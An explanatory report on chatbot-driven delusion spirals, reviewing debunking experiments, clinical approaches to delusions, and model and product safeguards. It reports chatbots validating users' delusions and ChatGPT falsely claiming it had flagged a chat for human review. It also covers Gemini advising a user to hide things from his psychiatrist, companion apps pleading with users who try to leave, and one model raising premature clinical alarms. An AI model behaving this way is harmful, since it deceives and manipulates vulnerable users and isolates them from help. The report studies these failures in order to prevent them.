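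Later surveys gave mixed results on whether debunking one conspiracy theory reduces belief in others. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on one of Trump's properties and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had gone through the earlier debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a shooting at a Michigan church and found no significant effect of the earlier debunking. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank and lost significance when the researchers adjusted for who had returned to answer. The church result deserves more weight than the Trump one because the researchers preregistered that analysis and had more than three times as many returning believers.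 Debunking may still carry over, but only to very similar events.

### Would it work on a chatbot spiral?

The conclusion that a chatbot could argue people out of a spiral with good evidence depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others.

Evidence given in conversation would help people in spirals only if they respond roughly as survey volunteers do. Costello and colleagues don't know whether their method would work on people who take part in conspiracy groups. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the conversation lowered belief by only about 6 points. The effect might be smaller still on someone like Brooks, who was hardly sleeping and had written to security agencies about his theory. Being very sure may be less of an obstacle than having built a life around the belief. In the election study, the strongest deniers changed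 the most, though they also had the most room to change.

Debunking a belief also requires evidence against it. Investigators have written at length about September 11, but nobody had published a rebuttal of chronoarithmics because ChatGPT had only just named it. A competent reader could still have checked its mathematics, and the Trump experiment suggests that limited evidence can be enough for a chatbot to weaken a belief. It is harder to say which facts would refute the belief that ChatGPT is a trapped god. Boissin and colleagues found that debunking lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 10 points, but lowered other unsupported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, by only 5.

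The person also has to be willing to listen. Brooks probably would have listened, since he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times. But others in a spiral write to his support group to insist that they were right. Even Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

The biggest difference from the experiments is the user's months of attachment to the chatbot. Changing the label from AI to expert had no effect on participants, but they had not named the chatbot or confided in it beforehand. An attached user might accept a correction from the chatbot more readily than from anyone else, or might decide that the company had tampered with it. Brooks's case doesn't show which is more likely, because he already had Gemini's answer when ChatGPT conceded.

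Finally, a lower rating would have to make a difference in the person's life. In the fourth experiment on promoting and debunking conspiracies, the share of participants who said they would publicly post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking. This suggests changes in belief can affect what people intend to do. The experiment did not measure whether participants slept better or trusted their families again.

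### What clinicians know about challenging delusions

Some people in chatbot spirals have a psychotic illness, and experiments on conspiracy believers are a poor guide to how someone with such an illness will react to contradiction. Zangrilli and colleagues, in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, studied recordings of psychiatrists talking to 14 newly admitted patients. The psychiatrists commonly asked what patients believed and how the belief affected their lives. They also questioned whether the belief was true, by challenging it directly or suggesting another explanation.

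That last approach often made patients defensive, according to *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, a review of clinical practice. The review suggests alternatives to arguing directly about the delusion, such as giving the patient another explanation for a symptom, for example that the stress of a divorce can cause breathing difficulties. Fourteen meetings are too few to show that challenges do lasting harm, and a patient who becomes defensive about a question may still think about it later.

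Avoiding the subject also has drawbacks. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* (2013) notes that many patients try to talk about their delusions, while many clinicians fear that discussing a delusion will make it worse. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned a strange belief could frustrate that user in the same way.

In cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis, the therapist asks why the patient holds the belief, and together they consider other explanations and ways to test them. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024) calls it the standard psychotherapy for these conditions. The review *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia* (2024) reports that it consistently reduces positive symptoms, which include delusions and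 hallucinations. The review also cites an analysis in which the therapy lowered the chance that people with early signs of psychosis would develop the full illness. This may be especially relevant to chatbot users whose unusual ideas are still forming. But one recent analysis of group therapy found no significant benefit for the severity of positive symptoms.

Metacognitive training is a less direct approach that teaches people about habits of thought, such as jumping to conclusions, without requiring them to defend a particular delusion. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* (2025) reports that it reduced delusions in three of five pooled analyses, but grades all of this evidence as weak. Short treatments may also help. *Brief psychological interventions for schizophrenia* (2025) reports small to medium effects on delusions across five studies.

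These therapies are evidence that people with delusions can reconsider them, but much weaker evidence for letting a chatbot argue with someone who may be ill. Debunking chatbots and cognitive therapists both start from a person's own reasons, but the chatbots in these experiments had only a few minutes and were instructed to persuade. A therapist usually has weeks or months, can notice that a patient is getting worse, and often works alongside doctors who prescribe medication. Even with those advantages, the team treating the 19-year-old attached to "Noah" chose not to debate whether Noah's advice was right.

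## What the model should say and avoid saying

The team treating the 19-year-old attached to "Noah" had to deal with replies that the chatbot had already given. A developer can change such replies in advance, by training the model further or by adding standing instructions to its context. Either kind of change is a model-level safeguard. Research on leaving groups may suggest what the replies should contain, but an inference from groups to chatbots needs three premises:

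1. The factor helps people leave groups, and isn't merely common among those who left.
2. People in chatbot spirals face the barrier that the factor removes.
3. A model can supply the factor without doing more harm than it prevents.

A chatbot should not insult its users to break their attachment to it, even though this could work. Disillusionment with leaders is one of the main reasons former terrorists give for leaving their groups, and some users look up to a chatbot much as members look up to a leader. But insults could do harm, because most of the users insulted would not be in a spiral, and some of the rest would be in crisis.

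### Withholding early validation

Research on leaving gives little support for withholding validation at the start. Former members mostly describe what led them to leave, long after they were first welcomed with praise. Most guests at the workshops Barker studied did not join, despite constant praise. The better evidence for withholding early validation comes from chatbots, whose early replies become part of the context for later ones.

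In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how much one early reply matters. They had a language model simulate users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression and try to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots over up to ten turns. Another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis.

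The researchers then went back to the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more. They continued the conversation twice from there, once with that reply unchanged and once with a calmer one in its place. After the calmer reply, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for all five turns they followed, with no significant sign of the effect fading. They did not test whether it lasted beyond that.

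It was also modest, at an estimated 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, perhaps partly because the simulated user had instructions to keep pushing for an unsafe reply. A real person might be easier to calm, or might resent the change of tone. The scores are also rough, since individual clinicians agreed only loosely with the automated judge, and slightly less with one another.

A chatbot can validate a belief without saying that it is true. In the simulations in *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), delusion-related language increased most in conversations about whether reality is fake. Chatbots in these conversations often made remarks such as "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories". That remark is accurate, and harmless in a philosophy seminar, but a frightened person may take it as confirmation. The study didn't test whether these remarks caused the increase.

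A chatbot might also accept a false belief to get the user to do something sensible. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same long conversation, in which an invented user called Lee comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. When Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, Gemini 3 Pro urged him to keep taking it because it would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. The advice was good, but Lee would no longer have that reason to follow it if he decided the medication was hiding the glitches.

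### Doubts, outside checks and other people

The evidence that residual doubt helps people leave groups comes mostly from people who left, and they may remember more doubt than they had. The barrier to leaving is easier to see in chatbot spirals, where ChatGPT talked Brooks out of his many doubts. A model can help a user hold on to a doubt by answering it honestly, which carries little risk. When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, GPT-4o instead assured him that "we are on the right track".

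Reminding users of an old doubt or admission is riskier. GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's earlier remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was certain of, and called it a red flag. Lee might have found this caring, but he might also have felt that the model was using his admission against him, as some high-control groups do with confessions.

The case for proposing an outside check is stronger, because one ended Brooks's spiral and a quick search ended Jadeja's belief in QAnon. But a badly chosen check can strengthen the belief. GPT-5.2, given no earlier conversation, rejected the simulation idea but offered Lee some perceptual tests of it. Someone who already sees glitches everywhere could count almost any result as another glitch. A check works better if the user says beforehand what would count as failure and someone else judges the result. If the user believes people are following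 them, looking for evidence may only increase the fear, so talking to a doctor or trusted friend is probably a better check.

The evidence for encouraging ties with other people is weaker than it seems. Several studies link outside contact with leaving groups, but less committed members also find it easier to stay in touch, so the contact may not be what leads people to leave. Many chatbot users were also isolated before their spirals began. It is much clearer that a model should not damage a user's existing ties. After the full conversation, Gemini 3 Pro advised Lee not to tell his psychiatrist the details of his "Awakening". GPT-5.2 refused to help him announce the simulation to his family and instead drafted a letter telling them that his thoughts had been frightening and that he couldn't carry this alone. Since some people have good reason to avoid their families, a model should ask whom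 the user trusts before suggesting someone to contact.

The evidence from groups for letting a user withdraw without humiliation is thin, mainly former believers' memories of being put off by mockery. But shame was part of Brooks's recovery, and tact takes little effort. A chatbot can also accept a fair share of the blame, which a worried relative usually can't do. This helps because being misled is less shameful than being foolish. GPT-5.2 told Lee that it should have redirected him earlier, adding, "That's on me, and I'm sorry for that". But an apology does little good if the old replies resume. ChatGPT apologized to Micky Small after the first failed meeting with her soulmate, then went back to being Solara.

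### Newer models on real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real conversations that had gone wrong. They chose 589 stretches of chat, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people whose logs were used in the earlier Stanford studies. After each of the user's messages, they gave the model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 scored the reply for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next real message.

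GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviors in 15.6 percent of replies, compared with 86.2 percent for the original chatbots. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers picked these stretches for their bad replies. GPT-4o had written most of the originals, but when the researchers ran it on the same stretches, its rate was only 50.3 percent. Selecting the worst replies would produce a drop like this even if nothing else had changed, though memory or instructions in the original app may also have made the originals worse. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the new GPT-4o replies is fairer and still shows a large improvement, from 50.3 to 15.6 percent.

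Other companies' models did much worse. The rate was 64.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 percent for Grok 4.20, run without its reasoning mode. OpenAI helped fund the research, which might make a reader suspicious of GPT-5.4's good result, but Google also helped fund it, and Gemini did poorly.

Avoiding delusional replies isn't enough to make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, produced slightly fewer of them than GPT-5.4. But in conversations chosen to test whether models discourage users from harming themselves or others, Qwen3.5-9B discouraged harm in only 5 percent of its replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Relationship-building behaviors, such as expressing romantic affection, appeared in 13.6 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies and 27 percent of those from the larger, newer Claude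 Opus 4.7.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, about which there is much less evidence. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes the model's results on user wellbeing as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. That is mildly reassuring, but a broad wellbeing score could stay the same while a model got better or worse at handling delusions.

### When a long history hurts and when it helps

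Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Every 100 extra messages was also associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behavior, even after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the same behavior had appeared in earlier replies. Copying from those replies therefore doesn't fully explain the increase.

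Nicholls and colleagues found that a long history made some models riskier and others safer. They tested each model with none of Lee's conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, and human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast was already at 1.65 with no history. But GPT-5.2's average fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.5's risk stayed low, and it became more likely to question the belief and point Lee toward help.

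The safer models probably improved because the history made Lee's state clearer. A single message about a malevolent figure in a mirror could come from a horror story, but that is much harder to believe after 50 turns about depression, isolation and glitches in reality. Claude still sometimes made mistakes with the full history, at one point telling Lee that it wasn't denying his awakening.

The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of conversation histories. A researcher played Lee so that his delusion steadily grew, so each added stretch contained stronger warning signs. In a real log, those signs may be hidden among jokes and work. The results for Lee also rest on one invented person and, in nearly all cases, a single reply per test. For now, developers can't assume a model that does well on a short conversation, or on one as dramatic as Lee's, will do well on a long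 and untidy one.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported a related test in which newer Claude models took over conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. The test was Anthropic's own and wasn't specific to delusions, but it supports the idea that training can teach a model to depart from what it appears to have said before.

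### The app and the model behind it

These researchers mostly used developer access, which lets programmers send text to a model without using the app that ordinary users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the Princeton-led audit, compared developer access with the app. A language model played the user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

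GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through developer access as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to results from developer access.

Results can also go out of date within weeks. In August 2025 tests through developer access, GPT-5's harmful behaviors outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, the helpful ones outweighed the harmful ones by a similar margin. A change in the test procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal, because GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same. OpenAI had probably changed the model while keeping its name.

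A model can give good advice and still miss something obvious. One simulated user took ChatGPT-5's advice and reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. The user was still typing throughout, and ChatGPT-5 continued to respond encouragingly.

### Instructions that helped and instructions that backfired

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated matched pairs of 16-turn conversations. Each pair had the same person and the same growing distress, but in one conversation the distress was tied to a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of replies, while four models that anyone can download did so in 41 to 61 percent.

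When told to rate the user's distress, these four models recognized it almost as often in the delusional conversations as in the others, so the problem was not a failure to notice distress. But during the most dangerous phase, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed users to help in only 8.3 percent of its replies in delusional conversations, compared with 37.2 percent in the others.

The researchers then had the four weaker models take an extra step before each reply, or gave them fixed safety instructions. The table compares the results with those of the same models given minimal instructions.

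| Addition | Confirming delusions | Directing users to help |
|---|---|---|
| Assess distress | No clear change | More often |
| Assess distress, then plan a reply | No clear change | More often |
| Assess delusion | No clear change | No clear change |
| Assess delusion, then plan a reply | Less often | More often |
| Plan a reply only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Summarize the conversation | No clear change, perhaps worse | Less often |
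| Fixed safety instructions | No clear change | More often |

Summaries probably backfired because they repeated the delusion inside the model's instructions. Assessing distress made replies less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but not in those involving a delusion. The only combination that reduced confirmation of delusions depends on the model detecting them, which some models do badly. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of the turns without a delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of the turns with one. The simulated users also reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged and the instructions were not all tested on the same messages.

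Shimgekar and colleagues gave chatbots a score from 0 to 1 for how delusional the user's latest message sounded. The score came from a classifier trained to distinguish posts in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and depersonalization from posts in forums about subjects such as cooking. They then simulated users based on frequent posters in the first set of forums. Over 34 turns with GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model, these users' scores rose by about 0.02 per turn. When the chatbots were given the score, it fell by about 0.02 per turn.

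The reversal is striking, but it only shows a change in how people talk, not in what they believe. A chatbot that always changed the subject would also lower the score. Many people with depersonalization know the world is real and are upset that it doesn't feel real, so the classifier may not measure delusion very well.

### One discovery and three replies

Suppose Ray, a retired electrician, has spent two weeks designing a wheel that is supposed to run on magnets alone. The chatbot has called his design promising. Late one night he writes that the wheel works, that he is about to spend his savings on a patent lawyer, and that he has barely slept since Monday. His sister thinks he is losing his grip, and he asks whether she is right.

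A validating reply might be: "Not at all. You're seeing something the experts have missed, and people doubted the Wright brothers too. Shall we draft a letter to the lawyer?" This presents his sister's worry as a sign of his genius and moves him closer to spending the money. It also adds another endorsement to the context for the next reply.

A blunt denial might read, "Perpetual motion is impossible. You are showing signs of mania and need psychiatric help." The physics is right and the diagnosis may be too, but nobody can diagnose mania from one message. The chatbot also gives no reason for dropping its earlier view. Ray asked an honest question and was told he seemed manic, so next time he may ask a different chatbot or not ask at all.

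A reply based on the findings about leaving might be: "I shouldn't have called this design promising, because I hadn't tested anything. A wheel like this would break some of the best-tested laws in physics, so I think there's a mistake somewhere. You were right to ask. I'd hold off on paying anyone for now. You could test the wheel by first deciding how long it would have to light a small bulb with nothing else attached, then asking someone who knows motors to watch. That can wait until you've slept, and if you still can't sleep, I'd suggest calling your doctor tomorrow. What has your sister noticed? If you'd rather drop the whole thing, that's fine too."

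The reply begins with the admission because it explains the change of view and places part of the blame on the chatbot. The reply then disagrees once, clearly, without starting a debate, and treats Ray's doubt as good sense. Ray sets the standard for the test himself, as Jadeja did. Someone else watches the result because the engineer Chad Nicholls kept asking ChatGPT what his failed tests meant. Asking what his sister noticed gives Ray a reason to talk to her without first admitting that she was right. If he had mentioned harming himself, or had not slept at all for days, getting him help quickly would matter more than anything about the wheel.

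Each part of this reply has some support, but no one has tested the whole reply on people in a spiral.

### Fiction, religion and true suspicions

A model that looks for spirals will sometimes wrongly flag healthy people. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an invented user's slide from mildly odd experiences into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began using clinical language on day 3 and advised the user to take a break from chatbots on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers call this premature, although the user did become psychotic. They didn't test a second script in which a tired, stressed person has a few strange experiences and then feels better, so we can't tell from their results how often Haiku would alarm someone who is well. Since spirals are probably rare, even a fairly accurate model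 could raise more false alarms than true ones.

Models also mistake real distress for fiction. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote in its reasoning that Lee seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him. In DelusionEval, a large Qwen model wrote in its reasoning about a user's real messages that "within the narrative, I am 'alive'" through that user's love. Asking "Is this for a story, or do you think it's happening?" would clear up many cases, but not all of them. The screenwriter in the Stanford logs, for example, fell in love with a character from a story.

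Religious belief is harder to handle, because a chatbot can't check whether God has answered someone's prayer and shouldn't treat that belief as a symptom. But it can respond if the person has stopped eating, stopped taking medication or decided to give away their house.

Some suspicions that sound far-fetched are true. In the summer of 1972, a blunt denial would not have helped someone who suspected Nixon's White House of involvement in the Watergate break-in. An outside check could have helped a great deal, because it can confirm a belief as well as refute it.

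### Would a colder model drive people away?

Users complained when GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a person who leaves a careful chatbot for a permissive one may end up worse off, but they have no data on how often this happens.

Careful replies can also be warm. In the 30-day test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised a break on 23 days. On the days when it consistently treated the user as unwell, it still scored 2.40 out of 3 for emotional support. Haiku 4.5 scored 1.06. Sterna and colleagues' raters often disagreed about support, but this gap is large. In the matched conversations, GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions about as rarely as Haiku 4.5 but was about half as dismissive of users' feelings.

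Warmth has its own risks. The two GPT-5.1 models in the 30-day test were very supportive but never suggested that the user take a break from them. Claude Opus 4.5 told Lee, "I'm still here. I'm not abandoning you." That reassurance might keep him listening while Claude directs him to other people, or it might give him a reason not to contact them.

### Who decides what is reasonable to believe?

A company that trains a model to question beliefs decides for millions of people which beliefs need questioning. It also has its own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. That goal could make a model too quick to reject any odd idea that might lead to a lawsuit.

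But companies have no neutral option, because making a model that agrees with everyone is also a choice, and Brooks's case shows what it can lead to. The objection is strongest for politics and religion and weakest for claims about the chatbot itself. OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT can flag a conversation for human review, so training it not to claim this falsely imposes no worldview. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how models behave. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticize them, though the company still decides what they are.

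In October 2025, OpenAI made its guidance on spirals more explicit, stating that models should respect users' real-world relationships and "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs". It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

In its constitution, a statement of principles for its Claude models, Anthropic favors "good judgment and sound values" over fixed rules. Its guidance on sycophancy is also general. It describes the fault as telling people what they want to hear, which could apply to a business plan as easily as to a delusion.

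OpenAI's and Anthropic's models describe themselves differently, which matters for people who think a chatbot is conscious. GPT-5.2 compared itself to an instrument that "does not hear itself". Anthropic's constitution lets Claude acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness, and when a user with no earlier history declared love for it, Claude Opus 4.5 said it couldn't give "a confident yes or no" about whether it felt the same. That may be a fair answer to a philosopher, but James, who thought ChatGPT was a trapped god, could easily have taken it as encouragement. After 50 turns of Lee's conversation, Claude told him without hedging that it was a language model reflecting his own ideas back at him.

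## What the product around the model can do

Even a model that answers every message well can't phone a user's doctor, clear its own memory or make a user stop and sleep. Stanford HAI reports that chatbots have no way to slow a spiraling conversation or steer an unstable person toward help. Those jobs need product-level safeguards, which are changes to the service around the model, such as what it stores, how long a session lasts and who is told about a crisis. Outside researchers can test thousands of a model's replies, but they can rarely change the product for real users and measure the effect, so there is little evidence on whether most of these features work.

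### Apps that argue with a goodbye

Some companion apps add a barrier to leaving by pleading with users who try to go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11 and 23 percent included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. An app can use a farewell to detect when a user wants to leave.

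The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". This was repeated 200 times per app. Two raters found emotional pressure in 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies to these goodbyes, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.ai's and 13.5 percent of Chai's, an average of 37.4 percent across these five apps. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion hinted at a secret, claimed that it would suffer, or described physically holding the user back.

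The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, pressured no users. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended their companions to plead or the models learned it from fiction. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can prevent the pleading, so leaving it in place is a design choice.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. That is more than 15 times as many messages, although the paper's summary gives the figure as up to 14. The four other kinds of pressure also kept people longer.

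Curiosity or anger, depending on the tactic, explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. Among the 250 participants who replied to the pressure, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" just after the chatbot companion had role-played grabbing their arm.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because even a harmless question might have drawn a few more messages than a plain farewell, which closes the conversation. Staying an extra minute and a half is also very different from a spiral. Still, a person trying to spend less time with a companion has to resist messages like "one more thing" every night, and a company could remove that obstacle by having the companion just say goodbye.

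### Break reminders and "I am an AI" notices

Reminders address a different barrier, the long, unbroken chats that take time away from sleep and other people. ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use, and several American states require companion chatbots to regularly tell users that they aren't talking to a human. New York lawmaker Alex Bores defended that rule in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, saying that people know they are using an AI but start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment.

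In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

Two other researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, think the notices could do harm, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's summary of their argument, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and grow more attached. It could also make isolated people lonelier by reminding them that their one source of support isn't a person. In the worst case, they suggest, a user might want to leave this world to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed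 in a final message before dying by suicide.

Their paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, and a single message can't show that notices cause suicidal thoughts. The argument about timing is more persuasive. In *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025), people who used chatbots for emotional support said they turned to them "when I'm alone", often late at night, so a notice is likely to arrive when nobody else is awake.

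For people in belief spirals, the notice also addresses the wrong belief. Allan Brooks and James both came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient, but neither mistook it for a human. In 300 hours of chat, Brooks could have seen a notice every three hours, about 100 in all, and none would have addressed whether his mathematics was sound.

Suggesting a break is more promising than reminding users what a chatbot is, because a break could help them sleep. Sleep is valuable to someone who may be becoming manic, whatever they believe. But a user can dismiss a suggestion with one tap. A session limit is harder to ignore, and a chatbot with one can still be useful. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot that ends each session within 18 turns, and reports a lasting drop in distress after one session. But heartbreak is a much more contained problem than a theory that someone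 has been building for weeks. A hard limit could also cut off a person who has just mentioned suicide, so it needs an exception that puts them in touch with a human.

### Fresh sessions and memory

A break does less good if the user returns to the same conversation. Earlier replies influence later ones, so starting a new session with memory turned off removes much of what has been supporting the belief. Users can do this themselves, as the 19-year-old attached to "Noah" planned with his treatment team. A product could make it easier by offering, in any very long chat, to reconsider the question from the beginning.

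The product could also label each reply that uses a stored memory. When ChatGPT drew on James's old chats, such a label would have given him a more ordinary explanation than a trapped god.

A determined user can undo a fresh start by pasting in old text, as one person in the Stanford logs did. Clearing everything can also remove signs that a user is unwell, and some newer models respond more safely when a long history contains those signs. A product might therefore drop the user's theory but keep a short safety note, for example that the user has stopped taking medication. That note would be a health record, and the user should be able to see it and decide whether the company keeps it.

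### A second opinion that is really separate

A fresh session helps most when someone uses it to test the belief. Users like Brooks struggle to do this because they keep taking their doubts to the source of the claim. A second model can help, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve a bad theory one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will approve it one time in 25 (1/5 × 1/5). But if their errors come from reading the same misleading summary, the second will nearly always approve when the first does, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in five. The second approval then gives the user hardly any additional evidence.

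Switching to another company's model doesn't solve this by itself. Au Yeung and colleagues note that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all show sycophancy. They also cite a test in which models often gave up their first position within a few turns when a user pressured them. A reviewer's first answer, before the user argues with it, is therefore probably the most useful.

A single product can partly separate writing replies from checking them. In the breakup chatbot, one call to the model writes the reply and another checks whether the conversation has made progress, such as whether it has challenged the user's belief. The developers split the work because a model that has to do both tends to comfort people without challenging them. This is a sensible way to catch a chatbot that has stopped disagreeing. But the checking model reads the last three exchanges, so it shares their framing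 and can't independently check the facts.

Ray, the invented electrician with the magnetic wheel, might naturally write to a second chatbot: "I've invented a wheel that runs on magnets alone, and my AI partner has confirmed the design. Can you verify it before I see the patent lawyer?" This tells the model whose idea it is, what another reviewer thought and which answer he is hoping for. A neutral request would be:

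> The attached drawings show a wheel that is meant to keep turning on permanent magnets alone. Would it work? Give the best reason to think it would and the best reason to think it wouldn't, then say which is stronger. What test result would show that it has failed? If you need information that isn't here, say what is missing.

Ray should attach his own drawings rather than the first chatbot's summary, which could repeat its errors and its praise. He should also ask which reason is stronger, because a bare list of arguments for and against could make settled physics look like an open question. Before he reads the answer, he should write down what would make him postpone the lawyer. He shouldn't do what Brooks did and take the answer back to the old chat for a verdict. If money is still at stake, the next reviewer should be a person who knows motors.

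A product could prepare such a request automatically and send it to a model that can't see the user's history, ideally one from another company. This needs a trial, because the evidence that it would help comes from a few people who did it by hand. It also suits beliefs that can be tested, such as Ray's belief in his wheel, much better than beliefs that no drawing would settle, such as that a chatbot is conscious. A person who feels watched may need a doctor more than a second opinion from a model.

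### Watching the whole conversation

To offer a second opinion at the right time, the product must detect when a conversation is going wrong. The user is badly placed to notice, because each reply differs little from the one before. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), researchers had three widely used models talk with invented psychiatric patients. All three crossed safety boundaries, and when the pressure increased steadily, they did so in the later stages. Most often, they reassured the patient with unwarranted certainty, slipped into a professional's role or encouraged an exclusive bond. A filter that checks single messages for dangerous medical advice would miss most of these failures.

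A detector that reads whole conversations could do better, and could step in when the model fails to. In one test that Au Yeung and colleagues cite, models offered a safety intervention in only about 40 percent of the turns that called for one. OpenAI already monitors ChatGPT automatically for signs of self-harm.

Detecting delusions is harder because they are so rare that even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. A flag should therefore trigger a simple, harmless response, such as an offer to review the question afresh, and a trained person should check the flag before the product does anything more serious.

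Monitoring also raises a privacy problem that a better detector wouldn't solve, because software, and sometimes staff, would be examining very private conversations. If a user already believes that someone is watching, monitoring would make that belief partly true. The Stanford researchers who suggested such filters acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

### Telling someone the user trusts

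Relatives often notice a chatbot spiral late because it happens in private. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult name another adult whom the company may alert. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. A small team reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers are worried, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a link to advice, but no part of the chat.

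This is careful design because the user chooses the contact in advance, hears about the alert before it goes out and can remove the contact at any time. ChatGPT once falsely told Brooks that it had flagged his conversation for human review, and OpenAI now has people who review some conversations. But the announcement includes no results, and the alerts cover only self-harm, so Brooks's writing to security agencies about chronoarithmics would not have triggered one.

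Extending the alerts to false beliefs would be hard to justify without the user's agreement. Most flags would be mistaken, and a message suggesting that someone is delusional could affect a custody dispute or a job. An alert could also put the user in danger. A woman who writes that her husband is tracking her phone may sound paranoid but be right, and the alert could go to him. Even a loving relative may respond badly, like the mother who called her newly converted son a fanatic.

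A better version might let users decide, while they are well, what counts as a warning. Someone with bipolar disorder could ask ChatGPT to tell their sister if they chat all night three nights in a row. This would respect consent and require no judgment about whether a belief is true. The user could still cancel the request in the middle of an episode, so the product might delay a cancellation by a day, as long as the user had agreed to this and could override it for safety.

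The case for an alert is much stronger when someone's life is in imminent danger. Even then, a teenager whose parents are violent may be safer if the alert goes to a crisis service or another trusted adult.

### Referral to clinicians and other people

Some people have nobody to name as a contact, so they face the same barrier as group members who see nothing better outside the group. A more supportive chatbot may not remove that barrier. Fortune (2026) describes a study of first-year college students in which texting daily with a chatbot built to act like an ideal friend did not reduce loneliness, but being paired with a random fellow student did. The study concerned ordinary loneliness, but it suggests that a product should try to connect people with each other, even if the other person isn't an expert.

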